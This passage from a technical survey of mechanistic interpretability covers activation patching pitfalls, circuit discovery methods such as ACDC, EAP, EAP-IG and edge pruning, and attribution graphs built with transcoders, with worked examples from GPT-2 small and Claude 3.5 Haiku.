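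Makelov, Lange and Nanda found this in GPT-2 small in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). They used DAS to look for name position in the MLP of layer 8, which lies between the heads that signal which name to avoid and the name movers that act on the signal. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 neurons but only 768 output dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations can't affect the rest of the model. The table compares patches in this MLP with patches in the residual stream just after it. A 100% fall in the logit difference would erase the model's preference for the right name.

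| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part of it that has no effect on its own. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect under the corresponding test. After replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, Makelov and colleagues found an MLP direction with an even stronger effect, so such a direction doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned.

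The same mechanism may explain why ROME works in so many layers. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated a ROME edit by intervening along one direction in the MLP's neuron activations. When they removed the part of that direction that can't affect the output, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed by creating a new path through an MLP that never stored the fact. This is acceptable for editing, which aims to change the model, but a successful edit isn't evidence of where the fact was stored.

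Wu, Geiger and colleagues, the researchers behind DAS, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They first object to the test itself, using a toy network from the original paper. The network turns an input x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third number carries the signal, and patching it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives an output of 5, as it should. Removing the part of this direction that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives only 1.8. They argue that even the faithful direction would therefore count as an illusion by this test.

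The figure of 1.8 depends on using the shortened vector without rescaling it, whereas Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length 1. Rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1 gives an output of exactly 5, so the faithful direction passes, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make matters worse. But the output of this toy network depends on only one direction in h, so every direction that can affect the output passes, including the illusory one. The network therefore can't show whether the test is a good one. The test did fail in GPT-2, where failure is possible because the MLP output has 768 dimensions.

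Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. When they repeated the GPT-2 experiment, the MLP direction switched only about 4% of answers, compared with about 70% for the residual stream. They would call 4% a failure to find anything, not a convincing illusion. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a component that moves the logit difference almost halfway is important, since three such components together would switch the answer. In the experiments on facts, they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues rightly say that many meaningless directions could pass such a test, and that DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples.

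The rest of the dispute is partly about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues see the result as a fact about the geometry of activations, which naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore. Makelov and colleagues admit that there is no agreed definition of the true explanation, and that the MLP might contain two real pathways that normally cancel, though the experiment with random weights makes such pathways hard to believe in. Both groups agree that, in this task, name position is in the residual stream after layer 8 and the MLP contributes little or nothing to it.

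Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything the model adds at a position passes through it. Patching the whole component is another useful check, although it can hide effects that cancel out. Lin and Liu list the underlying condition, that a patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit, among the assumptions of activation patching. They searched the main text of ten papers, and none had a section stating its assumptions of this kind.

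### Activations outside the normal range

In the two-number example, no real prompt produces the patched activation (0, 1). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, argue that patching commonly produces such activations. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They prove that, for almost any shape of natural range, patching coordinates this way will eventually produce activations outside it.

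They also measured how far three methods move activations in real language models. One adds the difference between two groups' mean activations, another replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and the third is Boundless DAS. All three produced activations that differed more from natural ones than two samples of natural activations differed from each other.

Such a difference can be harmless, for instance when it lies in directions that the next weight matrix maps to zero. Grant and colleagues built a small network to show when it isn't harmless. The network classifies inputs as A or B. On natural A inputs, either the first or the second of its three hidden units is active, and the third never is. Adding the mean difference between the classes to a B input made the network classify it as A, as intended, but only by activating the third unit. When they moved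 the altered activation back into the natural range of class A, the third unit switched off and the network no longer classified the input as A. The original experiment would have seemed to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't use.

The damage may also appear only in some contexts, so testing a patch in one context can miss it. In an extended version of the network, the same altered activation produced answer A when a separate context value was below 0.75 and a third answer, C, when it was above. Unaltered inputs produce C only when the context value exceeds 1.

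Self-repair can make the problem worse. If the next layer cancels part of a change, researchers may need a larger change to see any effect. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this is one reason why steering a model sometimes takes up to ten times a feature's highest natural value. They haven't tested the idea directly, but if they're right, researchers would have to choose between small changes that the model partly cancels and large ones that take it far outside its normal range.

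Grant and colleagues propose a partial remedy for DAS. For each patch, they average natural activations that already have the intended values of the variables, and add a penalty that grows with the patched activation's distance from this average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. On artificial data, training on the penalty alone reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting directions also worked better on classes left out of training.

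The penalty makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out, and it also discourages harmless differences. Grant and colleagues have no general test for telling the two apart. Until one exists, they advise researchers to report how far their patches move activations from the natural range and to repeat the patches in varied contexts.

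## Finding circuits among attention heads and layers

Patching a component can show that it affects the output, but not which other components it works with. Circuit discovery combines many patching experiments, or estimates that take less compute, to find the components and connections that together produce a behaviour.

### The model as a graph

Each component reads the sum of everything that earlier components have written to the residual stream. Researchers therefore treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output logits, and an edge runs from each node to every node that can read its output. They usually count a head's query, key and value as three separate inputs. A head in layer l of GPT-2 small (counting from zero) can read from the embeddings and from 13 components in each earlier layer, so the edges add up as follows:

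into heads: Σ_l 12 × 3 × (1 + 13l) = 31,320

into MLPs: Σ_l 13 × (l + 1) = 1,014

into the logits: 1 + 12 × 13 = 157

The total is 32,491, the figure that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) give in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*.

A circuit C is a subset of these edges. To run it on its own, researchers give the model the clean prompt but make every edge outside C carry its activation from the corrupted prompt:

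input to v = Σ_u [ i_uv z_u + (1 − i_uv) z′_u ]

Here i_uv is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to C and 0 otherwise, z_u is u's output in this run, and z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt. The search problem is to find a small C whose output stays close to the full model's:

minimise over C: average D(full model's output, C's output), with at most k edges in C

where D is often the KL divergence. There are 2^32,491 possible circuits in GPT-2 small, so every method has to take shortcuts.

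### The Mary and John circuit

Wang and colleagues searched by hand, starting at the logits and working backwards. They looked only at heads and left all the MLPs running. The 26 heads they found fall into seven classes, which the table describes for the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Class | Heads | Attention | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" to the first "John" | Record at "went" that "John" came before it |
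| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" to "went" | Produce the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" to "Mary" | Raise the logit for "Mary" |
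| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" to "Mary" | Lower the logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Varies | Take over when the name movers are disabled |

Path patching had identified the heads that affect the logits without going through other heads. To find out what these heads write, Wang and colleagues compared their outputs with the output vectors of the two names. This technique is known as direct logit attribution. It relies on the final residual stream being a sum:

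logit(Mary) − logit(John) = Σ_c (u_Mary − u_John) · o_c / S

where o_c is what component c adds at the final "to" and S is the divisor from layer normalisation. (The rest of the normalisation changes only the u vectors and adds a constant.) One ordinary run of the model gives every component's term. But each term covers only what a component writes directly to the output, so an S-inhibition head, which works through the name movers, could look unimportant.

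Wang and colleagues omitted S, so their values weren't properly scaled, but they report similar results when they tried to include the normalisation. Over 500 sentences, the more a name mover attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction (correlation above 0.81). They also tested copying in general by applying a head's value-output pair to the residual stream at a name and converting the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers passed the same test with the sign reversed.

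The next step back was to find what controls the name movers' attention. Path patching into their queries led to the four S-inhibition heads. These heads could be carrying the name "John", or the position where it first occurred. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences and measured the logit difference:

| Repeated name in the altered sentence | Original position | Switched position |
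|---|---|---|
| John | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Mary | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Switching the position alone made the model prefer "John". The six results roughly fit 2.31p + 0.99n, where p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the switched one, and n is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows, so position matters more than twice as much as the name. An attention map would not have shown this, because the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but carry the position of the first.

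To find the source of that position information, the researchers patched into the S-inhibition heads' values and found two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads. Giving these heads outputs from sentences with the positions switched lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. Patching into the induction heads' keys then led to the two previous-token heads. This account doesn't explain how the induction heads, which normally help copy a token, produce a signal about position. Three of the 26 heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) also have diffuse attention patterns, and head 5.8 gives "went" a weight below 0.1.

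Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident when they disabled all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, an early example of self-repair. They repeated the path patching with the name movers disabled and selected the eight heads outside the other classes that had the largest remaining effects. Only four of these behave much like name movers, and head 11.2 mostly copies "John", so this class is more of a leftover category than the others.

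### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when every head outside C outputs its mean, and let M be the full model. Wang and colleagues scored their circuit in three ways.

**Faithfulness** requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The full model's logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's differed from it by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. But a less complete circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers and the three diffuse heads, came within 0.1, so it would rank higher if faithfulness were the only criterion.

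**Completeness** is meant to catch this. If a model contains two parallel mechanisms and either one is enough, a circuit with only one of them can be perfectly faithful. The difference appears when researchers remove the same heads K from the circuit and from the model:

incompleteness = | F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

Incompleteness should be small for every set of heads K. It was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads, but this was not true of the 13-head circuit. Wang and colleagues then built K one head at a time, choosing heads that increased the score. This produced sets with incompleteness of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is missing something. It's unclear what, because the worst sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

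**Minimality** requires every head v to matter once some other heads K are gone:

minimality = | F(C without K and v) − F(C without K) |

Removing head 0.1 after the other two duplicate-token heads lowered the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60. For backup head 9.0, the best set of other heads found to remove first gave a drop from 0.45 to 0.41. Every head met the low threshold of changing the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's value.

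Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to make a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating the correct answer, "Mary", should cause errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentences were about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra text alone wasn't the cause. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

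These results all concern the choice between two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task is only about 80%, presumably because the right name must also score higher than every other word.

### ACDC: testing one edge at a time

Finding this circuit took a great deal of manual patching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* automates the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). Researchers still choose the prompts, the metric, the level of detail and a threshold τ. The algorithm then works as follows:

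1. Start with the full graph, H = G, and order its nodes from output to input.
2. At each node v, take each edge w → v in turn and let it carry its corrupted activation. Call the resulting graph H′.
3. If KL(G, H′) − KL(G, H) < τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise keep it.
4. Return H after visiting every node.

Step 3 compares H′ with the current graph, not with the full model. The threshold therefore limits the damage from each removal but not the total damage, and the result can depend on the order in which the algorithm visits the edges. If either of two edges is enough for the right answer, ACDC removes the one it tests first, because the answer stays right without it, and then keeps the other.

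On the Mary and John task, one run took eight minutes on a single GPU and found nine heads, all of them among Wang and colleagues' 26. To save time, this run didn't separate queries, keys and values. The negative name movers appeared only at a much lower threshold, along with many heads that don't belong to the hand-found circuit. When the algorithm optimised the logit difference instead of KL divergence, it never found them. That is expected, because removing a head that lowers the logit for "Mary" improves the logit difference, whereas KL divergence increases with any departure from the model's normal output.

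ACDC is sensitive to such choices. The table shows how well it recovered the edges of the hand-found circuit, measured by AUROC.

| What removed edges carry | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted activations | 0.869 | 0.589 |
| Zeros | 0.539 | 0.447 |

But replacing activations with zeros sometimes works better than using corrupted ones. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC recovered every edge with zeros but scored only 0.679 and 0.200 with corrupted activations. The reference circuit for the Mary and John task is also less certain than those for the compiled programs, because its 1,041 edges come from connecting every head in one class to every head in the next.

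The main obstacle to using ACDC on larger models is the amount of compute it needs. It has to run the model once for every edge, and the number of edges grows with the square of the number of components.

### Estimating every edge at once

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces these runs with a calculation based on gradients. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied it to edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. If L is the metric, the estimated effect of corrupting the edge from u to v is

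ΔL ≈ (z′_u − z_u) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

The first factor is how much u's output differs between the prompts. The second is the gradient, which measures how strongly the metric responds to a tiny change in what v reads. Running the model once on each prompt gives all the differences, and one backward pass, as used in training, gives all the gradients. Edge attribution patching (EAP) then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

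EAP recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, but its estimates of patching effects were poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. EAP can still succeed because it only needs to rank the important edges above the others. Syed and colleagues recommend using it to discard most edges, then running ACDC on the rest.

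An example with a single number a shows how the estimate can fail completely. Let the metric be m(a) = min(a, 1), which rises until a reaches 1 and is flat after that. Suppose a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

- The true effect is m(3) − m(0) = 1 − 0 = 1.
- The slope at a = 3 is 0, so the estimate is (3 − 0) × 0 = 0.
- Taking the slope at a = 0 instead gives (3 − 0) × 1 = 3, which is three times too large.

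The solution is to average the slope over the whole path from 0 to 3. It is 1 for the first third and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3, and (3 − 0) × 1/3 = 1, the true effect. This method is called integrated gradients, and Hanna and colleagues combined it with EAP to make EAP-IG:

score = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂L/∂(input of v), with k from 1 to m

At step k, the model runs on a blend of the two prompts' token embeddings that is k/m of the way from corrupted to clean. The model recomputes everything after the embeddings, so each step gives gradients for all the edges at once. But an individual activation may not move in a straight line between its two values, so the exact result in the example doesn't carry over to EAP-IG. Using few steps adds another error. With the five steps that Hanna and colleagues use, the slopes in the example are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the estimate is 0.6.

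Blending the prompts also lets EAP-IG use KL divergence. EAP can't, because it takes gradients on the clean prompt, where the divergence from the model's clean output is at its minimum and every gradient is zero.

Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits from both methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They used a faithfulness score that is 0 for the corrupted model's performance and 1 for the clean model's. EAP-IG did about as well as EAP or better on every task. The largest gaps were on two of them:

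- In making verbs agree with their subjects, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had undervalued the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, and many of the heads it selected had no edges leading into them.
- In naming the category of a thing, such as "gems" for diamonds, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 edges. EAP's circuit of that size was only halfway there.

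On the Mary and John task, both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits based on real patching quickly exceeded 0.8. EAP-IG's scores correlated better with real patching effects than EAP's on all six tasks, but its total error wasn't consistently lower. Its advantage was in ranking the few dozen most important edges.

### Optimising the circuit as a whole

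EAP and EAP-IG score each edge separately, although an edge's importance depends on which others are present. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead optimise all the edges together. They give each edge a mask z_uv between 0 and 1 that mixes its clean and corrupted activations:

input to v = Σ_u [ z_uv y_u + (1 − z_uv) y′_u ]

where y_u and y′_u are u's two outputs. With the model's own weights fixed, gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise the KL divergence from the full model, plus a penalty that pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. At the end, each mask becomes 0 or 1. Since every node now reads a different mixture, the model can't keep a single running residual stream and has to store every earlier output separately, which takes more memory.

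On a version of the Mary and John task with 30 sentence templates, edge pruning found a circuit as faithful as the next-best method's, with 2.65 times fewer edges. It also recovered both compiled programs perfectly. Bhaskar and colleagues tested their circuits on examples not used in the search, whereas earlier studies had often reused the search examples.

| Method | Cost | Evidence of accuracy | Main weakness |
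|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | One run per edge | Real patching effects | Slow, and sensitive to the metric, threshold and order |
| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Good at recovering hand-found circuits | Fails where the metric is flat or strongly curved |
| EAP-IG | In theory, five times EAP's cost with five steps | As faithful as EAP's circuits or more so | Still an approximation, with errors on single edges |
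| Edge pruning | A training run, with extra memory | Equally faithful circuits with fewer edges | May find a circuit that works for the wrong reason |

The last weakness also affected the search for directions in GPT-2 small's MLP, where optimising for the right output found a pathway the model didn't normally use. The ACDC study gives some evidence of the same problem in circuits. It tested an older method that learns masks for whole components, and the method partly succeeded even on a network with scrambled weights, which had no real circuit to find. Bhaskar and colleagues' method differs in several ways, so this result is a reason for caution rather than evidence that their circuits are wrong.

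Like activation patching itself, all of these algorithms find which components matter, not what they do.

### Where gradient estimates go wrong

By 2026, attribution patching was standard for larger models, but nobody had a general way to tell when to trust it. In June, Zhang and Wang (2026) offered one in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They wrote the true effect of changing an activation by δ as a series:

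true effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here g is the gradient of the output metric, so the first term is the attribution patching estimate. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. For m(a) = a², when a goes from 3 to 0, the first term is 6 × (−3) = −18 and the second is ½ × 2 × 9 = 9. Their sum, −9, is the exact change in m.

Zhang and Wang found that the curvature that matters comes from everything between a component and the output. Earlier corrections had used curvature in the component itself, such as the bend in a neuron's activation function. In three models, the downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Corrections based on local curvature produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

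The full matrix H would be enormous, but the formula needs only the product of H and δ, which takes one additional backward pass. For large changes, the method can divide δ into K steps and correct each one, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K². The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

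| Model and task | Uncorrected | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | Not run |

The correction worked well on the Mary and John task in most models, but in Pythia-410M the changes in activation were so large that a single step more than doubled the error. On prompts about facts, most of the error remained after five steps. Those experiments replaced one token with a random one instead of using a matched prompt, which may partly explain the remaining error.

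Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on models of this size, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for their one-step correction. But their estimate is for integrating separately along each head's own path. EAP-IG handles all the edges together and needs much less compute, so the comparison doesn't rule it out for large models.

Correcting every component is often unnecessary. Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score, the size of the second term divided by the size of the first, and correct only components that score above a threshold. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. In GPT-2 small, correcting only components above a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting them all, with 28% of the computation.

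One of the heads it flagged in GPT-2 small was 4.11, a previous-token head in the Mary and John circuit. This head had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th, and the correction moved it to 12th. Uncorrected attribution patching recovered 95% of the top 20 heads on this task, and the corrected version recovered all of them, so the errors matter most for components near the cutoff.

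The correction wouldn't help with min(a, 1), because the second derivative at 3 is also zero. Zhang and Wang's analysis assumes a smooth metric, and min(a, 1) isn't smooth. But their procedure flags any estimate of exactly zero, and taking five steps would give an effect of 0.6, the same as five steps of integrated gradients. Guided-AP, a follow-up method from October 2026, makes a few exact patching measurements and uses them to learn how to correct the other estimates.

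### Larger models

In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues applied edge pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3.88 million edges. The model had to evaluate Boolean expressions (combinations of "true" and "false"), given either instructions or worked examples. For each prompt format, they found a circuit with less than 0.04% of the edges, or about 1,500, that matched the full model's performance. The two circuits shared 62.7% of the smaller one's edges, and each worked well on the other's prompts. This suggests that the model uses much the same mechanism in both cases.

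By July 2026, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues had collected thirteen discovery methods in one software library, described in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). They had tested six, including ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG, on models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They had validated the other seven only on GPT-2 and the Mary and John task. They recommend EAP-IG as the default and say it scales to models with several billion parameters.

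Most of these methods are also limited by needing a matched corrupted prompt for every clean one. Seth and colleagues consider the difficulty of writing such pairs a main reason circuit discovery has stayed largely confined to a few standard tasks. Two of the six methods they tested, IBCircuit and CD-T, need only clean prompts. IBCircuit learns masks that preserve the model's performance while letting through as little information as possible. CD-T splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts and tracks both through the network.

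## Tracing circuits through learned features

The circuits that researchers found for the Mary and John task consist of whole heads and MLP layers. An edge between two of these shows that information passes between them, but not what the information is. Single neurons are often no clearer, because many are polysemantic. Researchers have therefore looked for circuits among learned features.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

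A sparse autoencoder takes an activation x, turns it into a much longer list of feature activations f, and rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. In the basic version, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

with the columns of W_dec kept at a fixed length. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance. The penalty leaves most of f at zero for any one token, so x becomes a sum of a few columns of W_dec, each of which is the direction of one feature. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and checking which tokens' logits it raises.

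An autoencoder describes an activation at one point, but tracing a circuit also requires describing the computation between activations. Connecting a feature before an MLP to one after it still requires tracing through the MLP's nonlinear neurons. A transcoder avoids this by predicting the MLP's output from its input, again with few active features, so its features stand in for the MLP's neurons.

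In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero. If y^ℓ is the real MLP output at layer ℓ, training minimises

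loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ aᵢ^ℓ)

Here W_dec,i^ℓ contains everything that feature i writes, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how strongly they activate.

Cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to several layers, produce shorter circuits than ordinary transcoders. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced this chain with features in layer 1. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the shorter graph left out. If this reinforcement happens in the original model, the shorter graph misdescribes it.

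### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. To explain one output on one prompt, they follow these steps:

1. Replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder's features.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, save its attention weights and the divisors from layer normalisation, and treat them as constants.
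3. At each layer and token, add an error node, which supplies the difference between the MLP's real output and the features' reconstruction of it.
4. Compute how strongly each active feature, input token and error node contributes to each later feature and to the output.
5. Remove the nodes and edges that matter least.
6. Group features that play the same role.
7. Test the resulting account by changing features in the original model.

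Steps 2 and 3 are necessary because the replacement model is a poor substitute on its own. The largest replacement model for the research model chose the same top token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test prompts excluded the easiest cases, since they were all ones that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. With error nodes and frozen attention, the outputs match exactly, but only on the prompt being studied.

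Freezing also makes the edges easy to define, because everything between two features is now linear. The edge from source feature s to target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s Σ_ℓ (d_s^ℓ)ᵀ J^ℓ e_t, with ℓ running from the layer of s to the layer before t

where a_s is the activation of s, d_s^ℓ is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ for each unit of activation, and e_t is the direction that t reads. The matrix J^ℓ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry a vector from one place to the other. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges:

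h_t = Σ_s A(s→t)

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4, and each unit of it adds 0.5 to the input of a "say Austin" feature. The edge between them is then 2. If a "say a capital" feature adds 1.5 and an error node subtracts 0.5, the total is 3, and "say Austin" is active if its threshold is lower than that. (These numbers are illustrative.)

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that each node's inputs sum to 1. If N is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

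B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

They keep only the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, typically one node in ten. They group the remaining features by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed a clustering technique that reduces this work.

The last step matters because the graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same output as the original model in a different way. The usual test multiplies a group of features by a negative number and measures the effect on other features and on the output. The researchers hold the MLP outputs at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so any effects on features before that layer agree with the graph by construction. Effects on the original model's output are therefore better evidence.

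Broader checks gave mixed results. In the research model, a feature's influence on another in the graph predicted fairly well how ablating the first would affect the second (rank correlation 0.72). But when the researchers made the same change in the original model and the replacement model, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later and diverged much further over subsequent layers.

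### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify Texas as the state and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it might have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin.

The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin". There was also a shortcut that bypassed Texas. The researchers labelled and grouped the features before running these tests:

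| Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" becomes less active, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" becomes less active, and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives words that aren't capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

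The California features came from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Swapping in these features gives the strongest evidence for an intermediate step, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce Sacramento. But it doesn't show how much the shortcut contributes when nobody intervenes. Some replacements that weren't US states needed larger injections, which suggests they fitted the circuit less naturally.

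Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, report the same combination of a Texas step and a shortcut in Gemma-2 2B, a much smaller open model. This replication isn't fully independent because Anthropic was involved, but it used a different model and different transcoders.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Haiku writes rhyming couplets and found that it represented possible rhymes before it began the second line. They had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break between the two lines, where features for the rhyming sound had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

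The researchers tested whether these features worked as a plan:

- They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", at one token at a time. This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break.
- They traced the earlier word "like" and found that the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model chose wording that led up to "habit" instead.
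- They added "rabbit" or "green" features to 25 other poems, and the line ended in the added word 70% of the time.

The second result is the most surprising, because it suggests that the model chose earlier words to suit a later one. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, either the transcoder lacked the right features or the model doesn't always plan.

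Work on open models suggests that this kind of planning is less common in smaller ones. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define a plan as an internal representation that causes the model both to produce a particular later word or concept (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning). (Ameisen also worked on the original study.) They studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found a short-range example. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model has features for "accountant" that help it choose "an" instead of "a". Suppressing such features made "an" less likely.

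Couplets gave weaker results. In the larger Qwen models, features that detect the approaching end of the second line cause heads to attend back to the end of the first line, where they pick up its rhyming sound. Replacing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the 14-billion-parameter model switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words it wrote leading up to the rhyme suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models plan couplets forwards but hardly backwards.

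In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested the line break itself in four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a feature there had a strong but brief effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the word that the feature promotes became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme didn't change. Jacopin chose features by the words they promote rather than from attribution graphs, so the experiment might have missed a plan that other features represent.

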